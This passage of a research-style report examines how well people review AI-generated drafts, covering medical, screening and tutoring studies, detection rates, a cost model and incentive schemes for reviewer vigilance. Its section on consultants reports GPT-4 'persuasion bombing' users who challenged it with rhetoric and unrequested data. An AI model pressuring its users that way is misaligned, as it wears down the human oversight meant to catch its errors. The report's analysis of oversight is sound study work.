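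When doctors could see the wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When they couldn't see it, their first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). Without this comparison, all 29 matches would have looked like overreliance, though about 20 of them would probably have happened anyway. The difference of about 17 points suggests that seeing the wrong suggestion does harm, but the sample was small and the difference could have been due to chance (*P* = .09).

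A doctor and an assistant may both be wrong because a case is misleading, or because the assistant has only the information that comes up in the conversation. A doctor who suspects the wrong disease will ask about its symptoms, which gives the assistant more material pointing to that disease. The assistant's answer can then seem to confirm the doctor's mistake. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, a radiology news report, describes a similar worry in medical imaging, where readers' expertise could protect them from a model's errors but could also anchor the exchange.

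On balance, the assistant helped. Doctors who could see it included the right diagnosis among up to three guesses in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% for doctors who couldn't. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the unaided doctors were not allowed to look anything up. One of the researchers also works for the company that makes the assistant.

Older experiments give stronger evidence that wrong advice does harm. The mammogram study mentioned earlier involved 27 radiologists who believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, while inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Like Qazi's trial, this compares good advice with bad. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence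 of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy well below the level reached without advice. So wrong advice probably makes doctors less accurate than no advice does, though by less than the full gap in Qazi's trial.

### Reasons that persuade without informing

If reviewers follow bare suggestions too readily, adding the model's reasons might help by giving them something to check. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, tested this idea at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. It receives thousands of applications a year, and its screeners reject about half before outside judges see them. The 228 participants included 72 staff, judges and affiliates of the programme and 156 students and recent graduates. They made 3,002 screening decisions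 on 48 real entries to a competition on fair access to health care.

The screeners judged entries alone, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject, or with that recommendation and a written rationale. Each screener worked under two of these three conditions, in random order. Everyone had the full application and a timer that counted down from two and a half minutes.

Three of the five criteria were factual: whether a prototype existed, whether the project addressed the competition's question and whether it relied on technology. The other two required judgement, such as whether the entry was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. Rationales made a difference mainly when GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry on one of the two judgement criteria.

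| GPT-4's recommendation | Agreed without seeing it | Agreed with bare recommendation | Agreed with recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

This pattern probably arises because screeners can check some of GPT-4's reasons more easily than others. If GPT-4 rejects a project for having no prototype, the screener can settle the matter by looking for one in the application, but nothing in the application can prove that a judgment of poor quality is wrong. A screener who thinks the project is good then has to defend a vague impression against a paragraph of specific criticisms, which is hard to do.

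A later analysis, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), found that persuasive rationales, and rationales that were consistent across the five criteria, drove the agreement. Screeners apparently treated coherence as a sign of correctness. This would be reasonable with five human reviewers, because five people who independently reach the same view are better evidence than one. But the same model had written all five rationales, and it had produced each rationale and its verdict in one run of text, so the rationale was not an independent check on the verdict.

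Time probably mattered too. The rationales ran to about 200 words per criterion, and reading all five closely would have used up the two and a half minutes. Screeners took about as long with rationales as without them, so reading GPT-4's reasons left them less time for the application. Data on mouse clicks loosely fit this explanation. When a factual rejection came with a rationale, screeners who clicked around more were more likely to overrule it. Looking further may have given them grounds to disagree, or they may have looked further because they already disagreed.

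More agreement with GPT-4 would be welcome if GPT-4 were right, but these entries had no answer key to check it against. The researchers also tuned the system to reject more than half of them, using a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. The best available standard is the opinion of independent expert judges, and published accounts differ on how the groups compared by that standard. In the earlier paper, screeners with bare recommendations chose better projects than both unaided screeners and screeners with rationales. In the later one, both AI groups beat unaided screeners. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on a version in which bare recommendations improved decisions and rationales did not. All three versions agree that adding rationales increased compliance without improving choices. According to Wright, it also led screeners to reject more projects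 that the expert panel would have advanced, because they stopped overruling GPT-4 in cases where overruling it had been right.

The experts from MIT Solve were swayed about as much as the students, which weakens the case for relying on expertise as the safeguard. But the researchers counted them as experts because of their connection with the programme. A staff member who has screened hundreds of applications may know little about maternal health in rural clinics, and a specialist in that subject might have been harder to persuade.

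### Talked out of an objection

A reviewer who isn't satisfied with a chatbot's answer can question the chatbot. Randazzo and colleagues studied what happened when management consultants did this. According to Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to work out a recommendation on a business problem. The researchers analysed the conversations of 72 of them who challenged its answers.

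When consultants challenged GPT-4, it usually argued harder for the same answer. Its replies appealed to logic, to the consultant's trust and to emotion. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output* adds that it produced large amounts of unrequested data and analysis. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". A consultant who questions an answer can end up with much more to check, and may find it easier to give in.

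Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, went further than the evidence when she told MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". A business case may have no single right answer, and if GPT-4's recommendation was sound, defending it with more data was appropriate. The behaviour is a danger only if the model argues as hard for its wrong answers as for its right ones. To test this, researchers would have to give people answers the researchers know to be right or wrong, have them challenge every one, and count how often they changed their minds in each direction. The consultants' conversations are much better evidence of how GPT-4 argued than of how often it led people to a wrong decision.

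GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and its developers have replaced it several times since. Newer models may respond differently when a user pushes back, and some, as noted earlier, change their answer when a user merely asks whether they are sure. A model that keeps its answer whether or not it is right is no more informative than one that changes it too easily, so a consultant who wants to know whether a market figure is correct has to look it up outside the conversation.

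### Reviewers who did better

The most encouraging results come from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), which tested 101 US radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years' experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan, typing in the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in.

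When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw the single diagnosis followed it in 25–31% of cases, and those who saw step-by-step reasoning followed it in 30%. They therefore rejected about 70% or more of the wrong diagnoses, at least twice the detection rate of Biro's physicians. Radiologists who saw the ranked list gave its wrong top answer in 63–80% of cases.

A good reviewer must also leave correct answers alone, but few experiments measure this. Here the false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs wrongly rejected, was 6–9% with step-by-step reasoning, 10–19% with the single diagnosis and 12–25% with the list. Radiologists shown the reasoning also caught more errors than those shown the list, but no more than those shown the single diagnosis. The reasoning group's overall accuracy was 12.2 points higher than that of radiologists without AI.

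These figures are not quite comparable with Biro's. Physicians in Biro's study had to correct an error in a portal message to be counted as catching it, whereas a radiologist who replaced GPT-4's wrong diagnosis with another wrong one still counted as overriding it. There were also very few errors to catch, since GPT-4 got only five of the 20 cases wrong in the first format, seven with the ranked list and four with reasoning. The radiologists may have done badly with the list because its errors happened to be plausible. Spitzer and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth.

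The advantage of step-by-step reasoning may also be partly due to GPT-4 being right more often in that format. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. They point out that this check excluded the cases where AI help mattered most.

Explanations helped the radiologists but only swayed the screeners at MIT Solve. This may be because explanations help reviewers who can test them and mislead those who can judge them only by how they sound. A radiologist can compare each step of the reasoning with the scan, and can spot the error if the reasoning mentions liver lesions that the scan doesn't show. A screener who reads that a project lacks originality has nothing comparable to check.

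Digital Health Insights reports on a 2026 study in Nature Medicine that doesn't fit this pattern. Primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with the help of a bare AI prediction, a written explanation or images of similar conditions. They too had the evidence in front of them, but adding an explanation could do more harm than good in some situations. A family doctor may see the lesion clearly but not know enough dermatology to check the explanation.

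The radiologists' task probably also helped them, because they had to name a disease themselves and could not finish a case just by approving what was on the screen. Biro's physicians could send a draft without thinking about it, and often sent it unchanged.

GPT-4 alone still did better than any group of radiologists. Even the two groups that rejected most of its wrong diagnoses lost more by overruling correct ones than they gained by catching errors. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that similarly found physicians and AI together did no better than the AI alone. It attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, which it says is strongest among highly trained experts. Telling doctors to be more suspicious could therefore help them catch more errors and still harm patients,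 if they also reject more correct advice.

Research with real patients also provides some reassuring, though indirect, evidence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in working clinics, compared notes from doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes from doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and the paper presents this as evidence that doctors were not adopting the chatbot's text wholesale. But the notes would look just as similar if the doctors had ignored the chatbot. And if doctors had copied one serious error in every few hundred notes, this test would almost certainly have missed it.

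### From planted errors to real ones

These percentages do not directly estimate the detection rate in an ordinary clinic, because wrong outputs were far more common in the experiments than they should be in practice, and in most cases the researchers had chosen or written the errors.

| Study | Reviewers | Share of outputs wrong | Origin of the errors | Result when the output was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
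| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians | 22% | Selected for the test | 67% of errors missed |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | 50% in the flawed group | Inserted | Score 14 points lower across all cases |
| Mammogram study | 27 radiologists | 30%, after ten correct suggestions | Inserted | 55–80% of mammograms rated wrongly |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 family doctors | 38% | The model's own, on hard cases | 57% matched the error, or 40% when it was hidden |
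| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists, including a group without AI | 20–35% | The model's own | 25–80% followed the error, depending on format |

Real error rates depend on the task and on what counts as an error. In the test with invented cancer patients, about 7% of drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. Hu and colleagues describe a study of messages from teenage patients and their families in which GPT-4 revealed confidential information without being asked in fewer than 1% of cases. Both studies used outdated models, and current ones should do better.

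Researchers plant errors so that reviewers get enough chances to catch them without having to read too many drafts. The 20 physicians in Biro's study reviewed 18 drafts each and had 80 chances between them to catch a mistake. If only 1% of drafts were wrong, they would have had to review 8,000 drafts, or 400 each, to get as many chances, and few doctors would volunteer to do that.

The high error rate probably makes reviewers look better at catching errors than they would be at work. A doctor who reads attentively will soon find an error if a fifth of the drafts are wrong, and will become wary. If only one in a hundred is wrong, the doctor may go for days without finding any, and Bainbridge's warning about people who watch for rare events begins to apply. The mammogram study came slightly closer to working conditions by starting with ten correct suggestions to build trust.

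Other features of the experiments tend to lower detection rates. Doctors in a simulation know that no patient will suffer if they are careless, and they have never met the patient. In practice, a doctor who gave a woman her hepatitis B injection last spring might well remember it when a draft describes her as unvaccinated. Errors that researchers write to be subtle may also be harder to spot than most of a model's own mistakes. It's hard to say which effects are larger, so we don't know whether ordinary detection rates are higher or lower than those in the table.

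The small number of errors is a more serious limit than the small number of doctors. If Biro and colleagues had recruited 2,000 physicians, they could have estimated very precisely how often physicians miss those four errors, but the estimate would still have been a poor guide to a fifth. A wrong dose of a common drug, a vaccination missing from the record and a failure to tell a patient to come in that day call for different kinds of checking, and a doctor could be excellent at one and very bad at another. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify, which suggests that detection rates should vary widely between errors.

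A clinic should therefore estimate its own risk using a range of detection rates. Suppose it sends 1,000 AI drafts a week and 2% contain an error that matters. If its doctors caught errors at the same rate as Biro's physicians, 13 of the 20 errors would reach patients each week. If they caught 70%, the share that the radiologists rejected when they saw GPT-4's reasoning, six would. That improvement is worthwhile, but the clinic would still send around 300 faulty messages a year, each approved by a doctor.

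## What does review cost, and does it weaken as models improve?

A clinic that has doctors check every AI draft pays for the checking even when the drafts contain no errors. Whether the checking is worth the money depends on a few quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of outputs per day |
| e | Error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong |
| d | Detection rate (share of errors caught) |
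| f | False alarm rate (share of correct outputs wrongly changed) |
| c | Cost of checking one output |
| H | Average harm from an error that gets through |
| W | Average harm from wrongly changing a correct output |

The number of errors that get through each day is N × e × (1 − d). If we measure c, H and W in the same unit, such as dollars, review pays when

e × d × H > c + (1 − e) × f × W

The left side is the harm review prevents per output, and the right side is the cost of checking plus the harm reviewers do by changing correct material.

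### What each catch costs

Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 drafts a day and its doctors spend one minute checking each, or nearly 17 hours in total. The language model gets 5% of drafts wrong, and the doctors catch a third of the errors, as Biro's physicians did. The clinic then switches to a better model that gets only 0.5% wrong, and its doctors, who now seldom see an error, catch only a fifth of them.

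| | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts per day | 50 | 5 |
| Errors caught | About 17 | 1 |
| Errors that get through | About 33 | 4 |
| Checking time per error caught | 60 minutes | 1,000 minutes |

These numbers are illustrative, but one minute is realistic for a quick check. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people given a bare chatbot answer to a hard question took 1.05 minutes on average when it was right and 0.89 minutes when it was wrong. They rejected only 22% of the wrong answers, though the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong.

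Patients are much safer after the switch, mainly because the better model makes 45 fewer errors a day. The doctors now spend 17 hours a day checking drafts and remove one error. Most of the rise in time per catch comes from errors being rarer. Even if the doctors still caught a third of them, each catch would take 600 minutes, because they would have to read ten times as many drafts as before to find one.

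If a doctor's time costs $2 a minute, and we ignore false alarms, reviewing the first model's answers is worth the cost when a missed error does more than $120 of harm on average. For the better model, the threshold is $2,000. An invented vaccination might well do enough harm to justify reviewing the first model's answers but not the better model's, while a wrong dose of a blood thinner could justify reviewing both.

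False alarms can change whether review is worthwhile. If the doctors wrongly change 2% of the correct drafts, they spoil 19 a day with the first model, about one for every error they catch. With the better model, they spoil 20 for every error they catch. If a spoiled draft does a tenth as much harm as a missed error, reviewing the better model's drafts does about twice as much harm as it prevents, before counting the doctors' pay. Most needless edits to a patient message are harmless, so W is probably tiny there. A needless change to a diagnosis can do more harm, as the results of Spitzer's radiologists showed. Zanardelli (2025), in *The human-machine paradox*, disputes the common assumption among managers that adding a person is always the safe choice.

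In this example, patients are safer with the better model even if doctors stop reading its drafts, because it makes only five errors a day, while 33 of the first model's errors got past review each day. A better model that makes doctors careless is more likely to harm patients where doctors were catching most errors to begin with. If they had caught 90% of the first model's errors, only five a day would have got through. A new model that made ten errors a day would then leave patients worse off if doctors caught fewer than half of them.

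Two models with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A company that chose between them on accuracy could pay for a third more review. Review is a common expense. In another study the paper cites, 74% of 86 deployed systems relied mainly on human evaluation.

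### Why reviewers may miss more when errors are rare

The fall in the detection rate from a third to a fifth is a guess, but there are good reasons to expect some fall. The best studied is the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of things when they are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, even trained radiologists and airport security officers are affected.

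*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People's ability to tell images with a target from images without one stayed about the same on average, but they wanted more evidence before reporting a target.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects review. Suppose a doctor's suspicion of correct drafts follows a bell curve, and suspicion of wrong drafts follows an equally wide curve whose average is two standard deviations higher. A doctor who objects to every draft above the midpoint between the two averages catches 84% of the errors and wrongly objects to 16% of the correct drafts. A doctor who objects only when suspicion is one standard deviation stronger than that catches 50% of the errors and wrongly objects to 2% of the correct drafts. If five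 drafts in 1,000 are wrong, the first doctor raises 158 false alarms and catches about four errors, while the second raises 23 and catches two or three. When errors are rare, the second doctor's lower detection rate may reflect a sensible choice rather than laziness.

Feedback makes the prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right, probably because people who are repeatedly told they were right to report nothing learn to expect nothing. Doctors who approve messages rarely get such feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect on their reviews. The shift can reverse when people sort items into categories without feedback. As clear cases become rare, they start counting borderline ones. A doctor who reacted this way would begin correcting trivial details, which would raise the false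 alarm rate. The size of the average effect is also uncertain, since Caruso and colleagues had usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons, and smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

Another explanation is that people stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of the images, and examined how often their minds wandered. They attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering, which fits Bainbridge's warning about uneventful displays. A clinic choosing a remedy needs to know the cause, because a break should help a doctor whose mind has wandered but not one who has learned to expect correct drafts.

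Reviewers also learn to trust a machine that is usually right. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked people to look for a T among similar shapes. Boxes on the images marked what a machine-learning program had supposedly found, though the researchers had placed them. In an experiment with 208 people, the boxes were right between 50% and 95% of the time. Sometimes a box marked the wrong shape in an image without a T, a mistake anyone could catch by looking inside the box. Nearly everyone caught these mistakes when the boxes were often wrong. People with the 95% accurate boxes caught a significantly smaller share of them than people with the 50% accurate ones, although each person in the 95% group saw only two. In a follow-up with boxes that were 70% to 90% accurate, the trend was similar but could have been due to chance.

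People with more accurate boxes still gave more right answers overall, just as patients in the clinic example were still better off. The problem was trusting the boxes too much. Among people whose boxes were right half the time, those who overestimated the boxes' accuracy correctly answered 67% of the images with wrong boxes, compared with 85% for those who estimated it correctly.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of a worker who has limited time and decides how much effort to put into each project. If the worker judges the AI's ability accurately, a better AI always improves their combined results, because the worker can safely spend less time on each project and finish more of them. If the worker overestimates the AI, the worker puts in too little effort, and over some range a more capable AI makes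 the results worse. If the worker underestimates it, results still improve, but more slowly. For a clinic, telling doctors a new model's measured error rate could therefore matter as much as buying the model.

Skill may fade too. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model, credited to Singh and colleagues, in which people keep a skill by working through cases that the AI gets wrong and lose it on cases they leave to the AI. To keep their skill steady, they must work on at least this share of all cases:

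γ / (φ × e + γ)

Here φ is the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting. If people learn ten times as fast as they forget, they must work on 67% of cases when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and on 95% when it is wrong 0.5% of the time. These figures assume that people learn nothing from checking a correct answer. If doing so teaches them half as much as working through a wrong one, the shares fall to 16% and 17%, so the required work barely increases as the AI improves.

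None of these researchers had people review chatbot prose at two different error rates. The nearest evidence is an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. On the whole, though, they gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, by Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 577 people worked with generative AI that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases, and those who saw more errors used it less. This supports the idea that people learn how much to trust an AI from the errors they see, but the participants were making diagrams, not reviewing prose.

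The effect could be stronger in reading than in image search, because a doctor doesn't know what form the next error will take, while a person looking for a T knows exactly what it looks like. It could be weaker if the doctor opens the vaccination record for every draft, since the doctor will then find a false vaccination however rare it is.

### Can an employer pay for vigilance?

If doctors grow careless because checking rarely turns up errors, a clinic might try paying them for good results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in 2025 that this becomes harder as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) restates and extends the argument. The simplified version below assumes that a reviewer either checks a draft or doesn't.

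1. The employer can't see how carefully a reviewer reads. It sees only whether the final output is correct, and pays a reward R when it is.
2. A reviewer who approves everything unread still earns the reward whenever the AI was right, which comes to R × (1 − e) per output on average.
3. A reviewer who checks also earns it for the errors caught, which adds R × e × d, but bears the cost c of checking.
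4. Checking is therefore worthwhile for the reviewer only if R × e × d is greater than c, so R must be greater than c / (e × d).
5. As e approaches zero, the necessary reward grows without limit.

Suppose checking a draft takes $2 worth of a doctor's effort and catches a third of errors. To make checking worthwhile for the doctor, the clinic must pay more than $120 for each correct draft if the error rate is 5%, and more than $1,200 if it is 0.5%. At the lower rate nearly every draft is correct, so a clinic with 1,000 drafts a day would pay about $1.2 million a day for checking that takes $2,000 worth of effort.

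Fining doctors for errors doesn't solve this if the clinic can take back only what it has already paid them. Random spot checks don't either, because most of the drafts inspected would have been correct without any effort from the doctor. More elaborate schemes, such as a bonus for a perfect month, might cost less. Yin and colleagues prove that when pay depends only on correctness, even the best scheme must cost more and more as errors become rarer, but their lower limit on that cost rises only with the logarithm of 1/e, where e is the error rate. When the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, the limit rises by a factor of about 1.8 for a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, while the cost of a simple reward rises by a factor of ten.

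According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a firm in this position may rationally delay adopting better AI, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. Economists had reached the last idea earlier. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua built a formal model in which people have less reason to stay attentive as AI gets better, so a weaker algorithm can produce better combined results. Stanford HAI’s *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* describes work by Susan Athey and co-authors in which a firm may do better to leave a decision to a person, even when the AI would be more accurate, because having authority motivates the person to pay attention.

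The conclusion depends heavily on the first step, in which the employer pays for correct outputs and not for catches. If the clinic can confirm each catch, for instance by comparing the draft with the patient's record after a doctor flags it, it can instead pay a bounty for each error found. The bounty still has to rise from $120 to $1,200 when errors become ten times rarer, but the clinic pays it a tenth as often, so the total stays at about $2,000 a day. However, doctors' earnings would depend on luck, and they would have a reason to report trivial problems as errors.

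The argument also depends on reviewers caring only about money and effort. Most doctors care about their patients, and fear losing their licence far more than losing a bonus. But according to the Wharton summary, professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. The low detection rate among physicians in Biro's study gives this some support, although no real patients depended on them.

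Even a generous reward may not make reviewers attentive enough. In the experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, paying more for rare targets helped people find them, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted. Rewards can also overcorrect. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes much overreliance to poor incentives, but it also found that bonuses adjusted to the situation could make people rely less on an AI even when it was clearly better than they were. In the cost model, such a bonus raises both f and d.

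A single reward can also affect similar reviewers very differently. At $120 per correct draft and a 5% error rate, a doctor who would catch 34% of errors gains slightly by checking, while one who would catch 32% does better by approving everything unread. Vishnoi (2026) similarly finds, in a more general model of workers deciding whether to verify AI output, that tiny differences in their ability to verify can produce sharply different behaviour.

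Yin and colleagues propose planting errors to keep reviewers alert. If the clinic plants known errors in 2% of drafts and pays $300 for each one found, a doctor who catches a third of them earns $2 per draft on average, just enough to compensate for the effort. This costs the clinic about $2,000 a day, no matter how rare real errors are. Planted errors should also weaken the prevalence effect, because doctors would see five times as many wrong drafts as before.

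This remedy requires the clinic to control the software, which must hold back any planted error that a doctor misses. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, or doctors will learn to look for the wrong thing. Making errors more common can also make reviewers too suspicious. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked, inserting bursts of images with frequent targets and feedback, also increased false alarms. Yin and colleagues calculate that their method could save 70–80% of a budget for labelling data, but their simulated workers respond to bonuses exactly as the theory predicts.

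The Wharton summary also recommends AI that is predictably weak at certain tasks. If all the better model's errors fell in the tenth of drafts that mention a dose, doctors could check only those drafts. The error rate among them would be 5%, and the reward needed would fall back to $120. When errors can turn up unpredictably in any draft, doctors have to check every draft.

### When is review feasible?

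The cost model leads to five conditions for feasible review.

1. *Checking is much quicker than producing.* If a doctor needs three minutes to write a reply and two and a half to check a draft properly, the draft saves 30 seconds at best, and less if it needs correcting. Checking is quick when a reviewer can look up each claim, and slow when it means working out the answer again, as it does with omissions.

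2. *The reviewer has independent evidence.* A doctor without the vaccination record can catch more false vaccinations only by being more suspicious, which also means striking out true ones. With the record, the doctor can raise d without raising f. The chatbot's own explanation is not independent evidence, though it may direct the reviewer to some.

3. *The volume fits the staff's time.* N × c has to fit within the hours available. If the clinic in the example has five hours a day for review instead of 17, its doctors can check 300 drafts properly or give all 1,000 about 18 seconds each. The second option keeps a human in the loop on paper, but the detection rate will probably fall.

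4. *The delay is tolerable.* A one-minute check can mean a much longer wait, because drafts queue up. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average time to approval is the checking time divided by the share of the day the reviewer is free. A reviewer who is busy 90% of the time takes ten minutes on average to clear a one-minute draft, and one who is busy 98% of the time takes 50. That is fine for a portal message about a repeat prescription, but not for a live chat with someone who has chest pain.

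5. *The harm justifies the cost.* The harm that review prevents, e × d × H, must exceed the cost of checking plus the harm from false alarms. This becomes harder to satisfy as e falls, so a clinic may reasonably stop checking appointment reminders while it continues to check advice about doses. But worthwhile review does not make a system safe enough to use. If each of the four errors that get through every day could kill someone, checking would easily pay for itself, and the clinic still shouldn't send the drafts.

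## Where can teachers and tutors check a chatbot?

A teacher can check a chatbot-written worksheet on Sunday evening and use it with thirty students on Monday. A tutor who sends a chatbot's replies in a live chat has only seconds to check each one. A student who asks a chatbot for homework help usually has nobody to check the answer. Whether a chatbot's use meets the five conditions for feasible review therefore depends on the setting, even when the chatbot is the same.

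| | Live tutoring | Lesson materials | Marking and feedback | Homework alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks, and when | Tutor, before each message | Teacher, before the lesson | Teacher, before marks go out | Student, while reading |
| Is checking quicker than producing? | Slightly, for one-line messages | Usually | Often not, for essays | Not if the subject is new |
| Independent evidence | The question and the tutor's own knowledge | Textbook or syllabus | The student's work and the marking criteria | A textbook, if the student opens it |
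| Volume | Several students at once | One check serves a whole class | Every student's work | One student's questions |
| Tolerable delay | Seconds | Days | Days | None needed |
| Harm from a missed error | Often small, since the student tries again | A whole class learns it | An unfair mark or a misleading comment | A false belief that nobody notices |

### A tutor who approves every message

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and Eedi, a British maths platform, tested live tutoring in which a human reviewed the chatbot's messages before students saw them. The trial ran for seven weeks with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered help and then asked the question again. For 91 students, the help was a ready-made hint about that particular mistake. The other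 74 got a live chat with either a human tutor alone or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, supervised by a human tutor. The platform chose between the two at random for each chat.

Seventeen tutors, all qualified teachers, did both jobs. When supervising, they read each message LearnLM drafted, then approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw it. They were supposed to keep revising until they would be happy to send the message as their own.

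| Share of students who succeeded | Hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the same unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

When students retried the question, they did clearly better after either kind of chat than after a hint. On the next topic, students who had worked with LearnLM were 5.5 percentage points ahead of those who had worked with a tutor alone. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM sessions were better at 93.6%, which is encouraging, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so the data are also compatible with no difference.

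Nobody in the trial used LearnLM without supervision, so the results can't show how much the tutors' checking contributed. Without it, students might have done just as well or given up in frustration.

### What the tutors changed, and what they may have missed

The tutors sent 2,691 (74.4%) of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged and edited or replaced the other 926. Some edits only removed an emoji, which one tutor thought looked fake to students.

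The most common reason for a change, at 44.3%, was pacing. LearnLM was instructed to teach by asking questions, and it sometimes kept asking a student to explain an answer after the student had got it right and wanted to leave. Another 19.5% of the changes adjusted the tone, and 33.6% were for "factual or contextual clarity". The paper's example of a clarity change is milder than correcting an error. LearnLM had asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant in the context of a graph, and the tutor instead asked how many students were in the class.

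The paper reports only five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed it to 3. Another asked for three numbers when there were two, and a third contained a stray Chinese word for "triangle".

However, the review that found these five errors covered only the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or replaced. The paper describes an audit of the "full corpus", but the audit seems only to have counted the approved drafts, and the appendices report no search for errors among them. If a tutor overlooked a mistake and pressed "approve", the draft was counted as good. The 0.1% is therefore the share of drafts that contained an error and that a tutor edited or replaced. The trial gives no detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors the tutors missed.

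If the tutors missed nothing, LearnLM made five errors. If they caught only a third, as Biro's physicians did, it made 15 and students received ten of them. An independent check would have taken little time. If someone had read 300 randomly chosen approved drafts and found no errors, we could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the approved drafts, or at most about 27, were wrong. Reading all 2,691 at half a minute each would have taken about 22 hours.

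The tutors probably missed few errors. The platform gave LearnLM the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misunderstanding, so it had little need to guess. The messages were short, and a maths teacher can quickly see that 6 and 9 share a factor of 3. The students' results also make frequent serious errors unlikely. But these advantages come largely from the subject. The researchers doubt that the results are a good guide to history or literature, where questions rarely have one right answer and the likely mistakes are harder to list in advance.

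### How many students can one tutor supervise?

Fourteen of the 17 tutors said LearnLM was most useful for letting them support several students at once. After the trial, the researchers tested this informally. Six tutors did their usual job while six others played students and opened a new chat every minute, until the working tutor asked for help or left a student waiting more than a minute.

| | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor |
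|---|---|---|
| Chats at once | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Average length of a chat | 3.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Chats per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Cost per chat | £1.00 | £0.86 |

A tutor with LearnLM could handle about 50% more chats at once, but each chat took longer, so the number completed per hour rose by 16%. Checking was only a little quicker than writing.

A chat in the trial had about eight turns. At 41 chats an hour, a tutor would have about 11 seconds for each draft, including the time to remember which student it was for. That may be enough to check a line of arithmetic. But a company that set staffing levels by these figures would be relying on the least tested part of the trial. The test measured how many chats tutors could handle before they fell behind, but not how many errors they let through at that speed, and a tutor can keep up by reading less carefully.

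### A tutor who asks for advice

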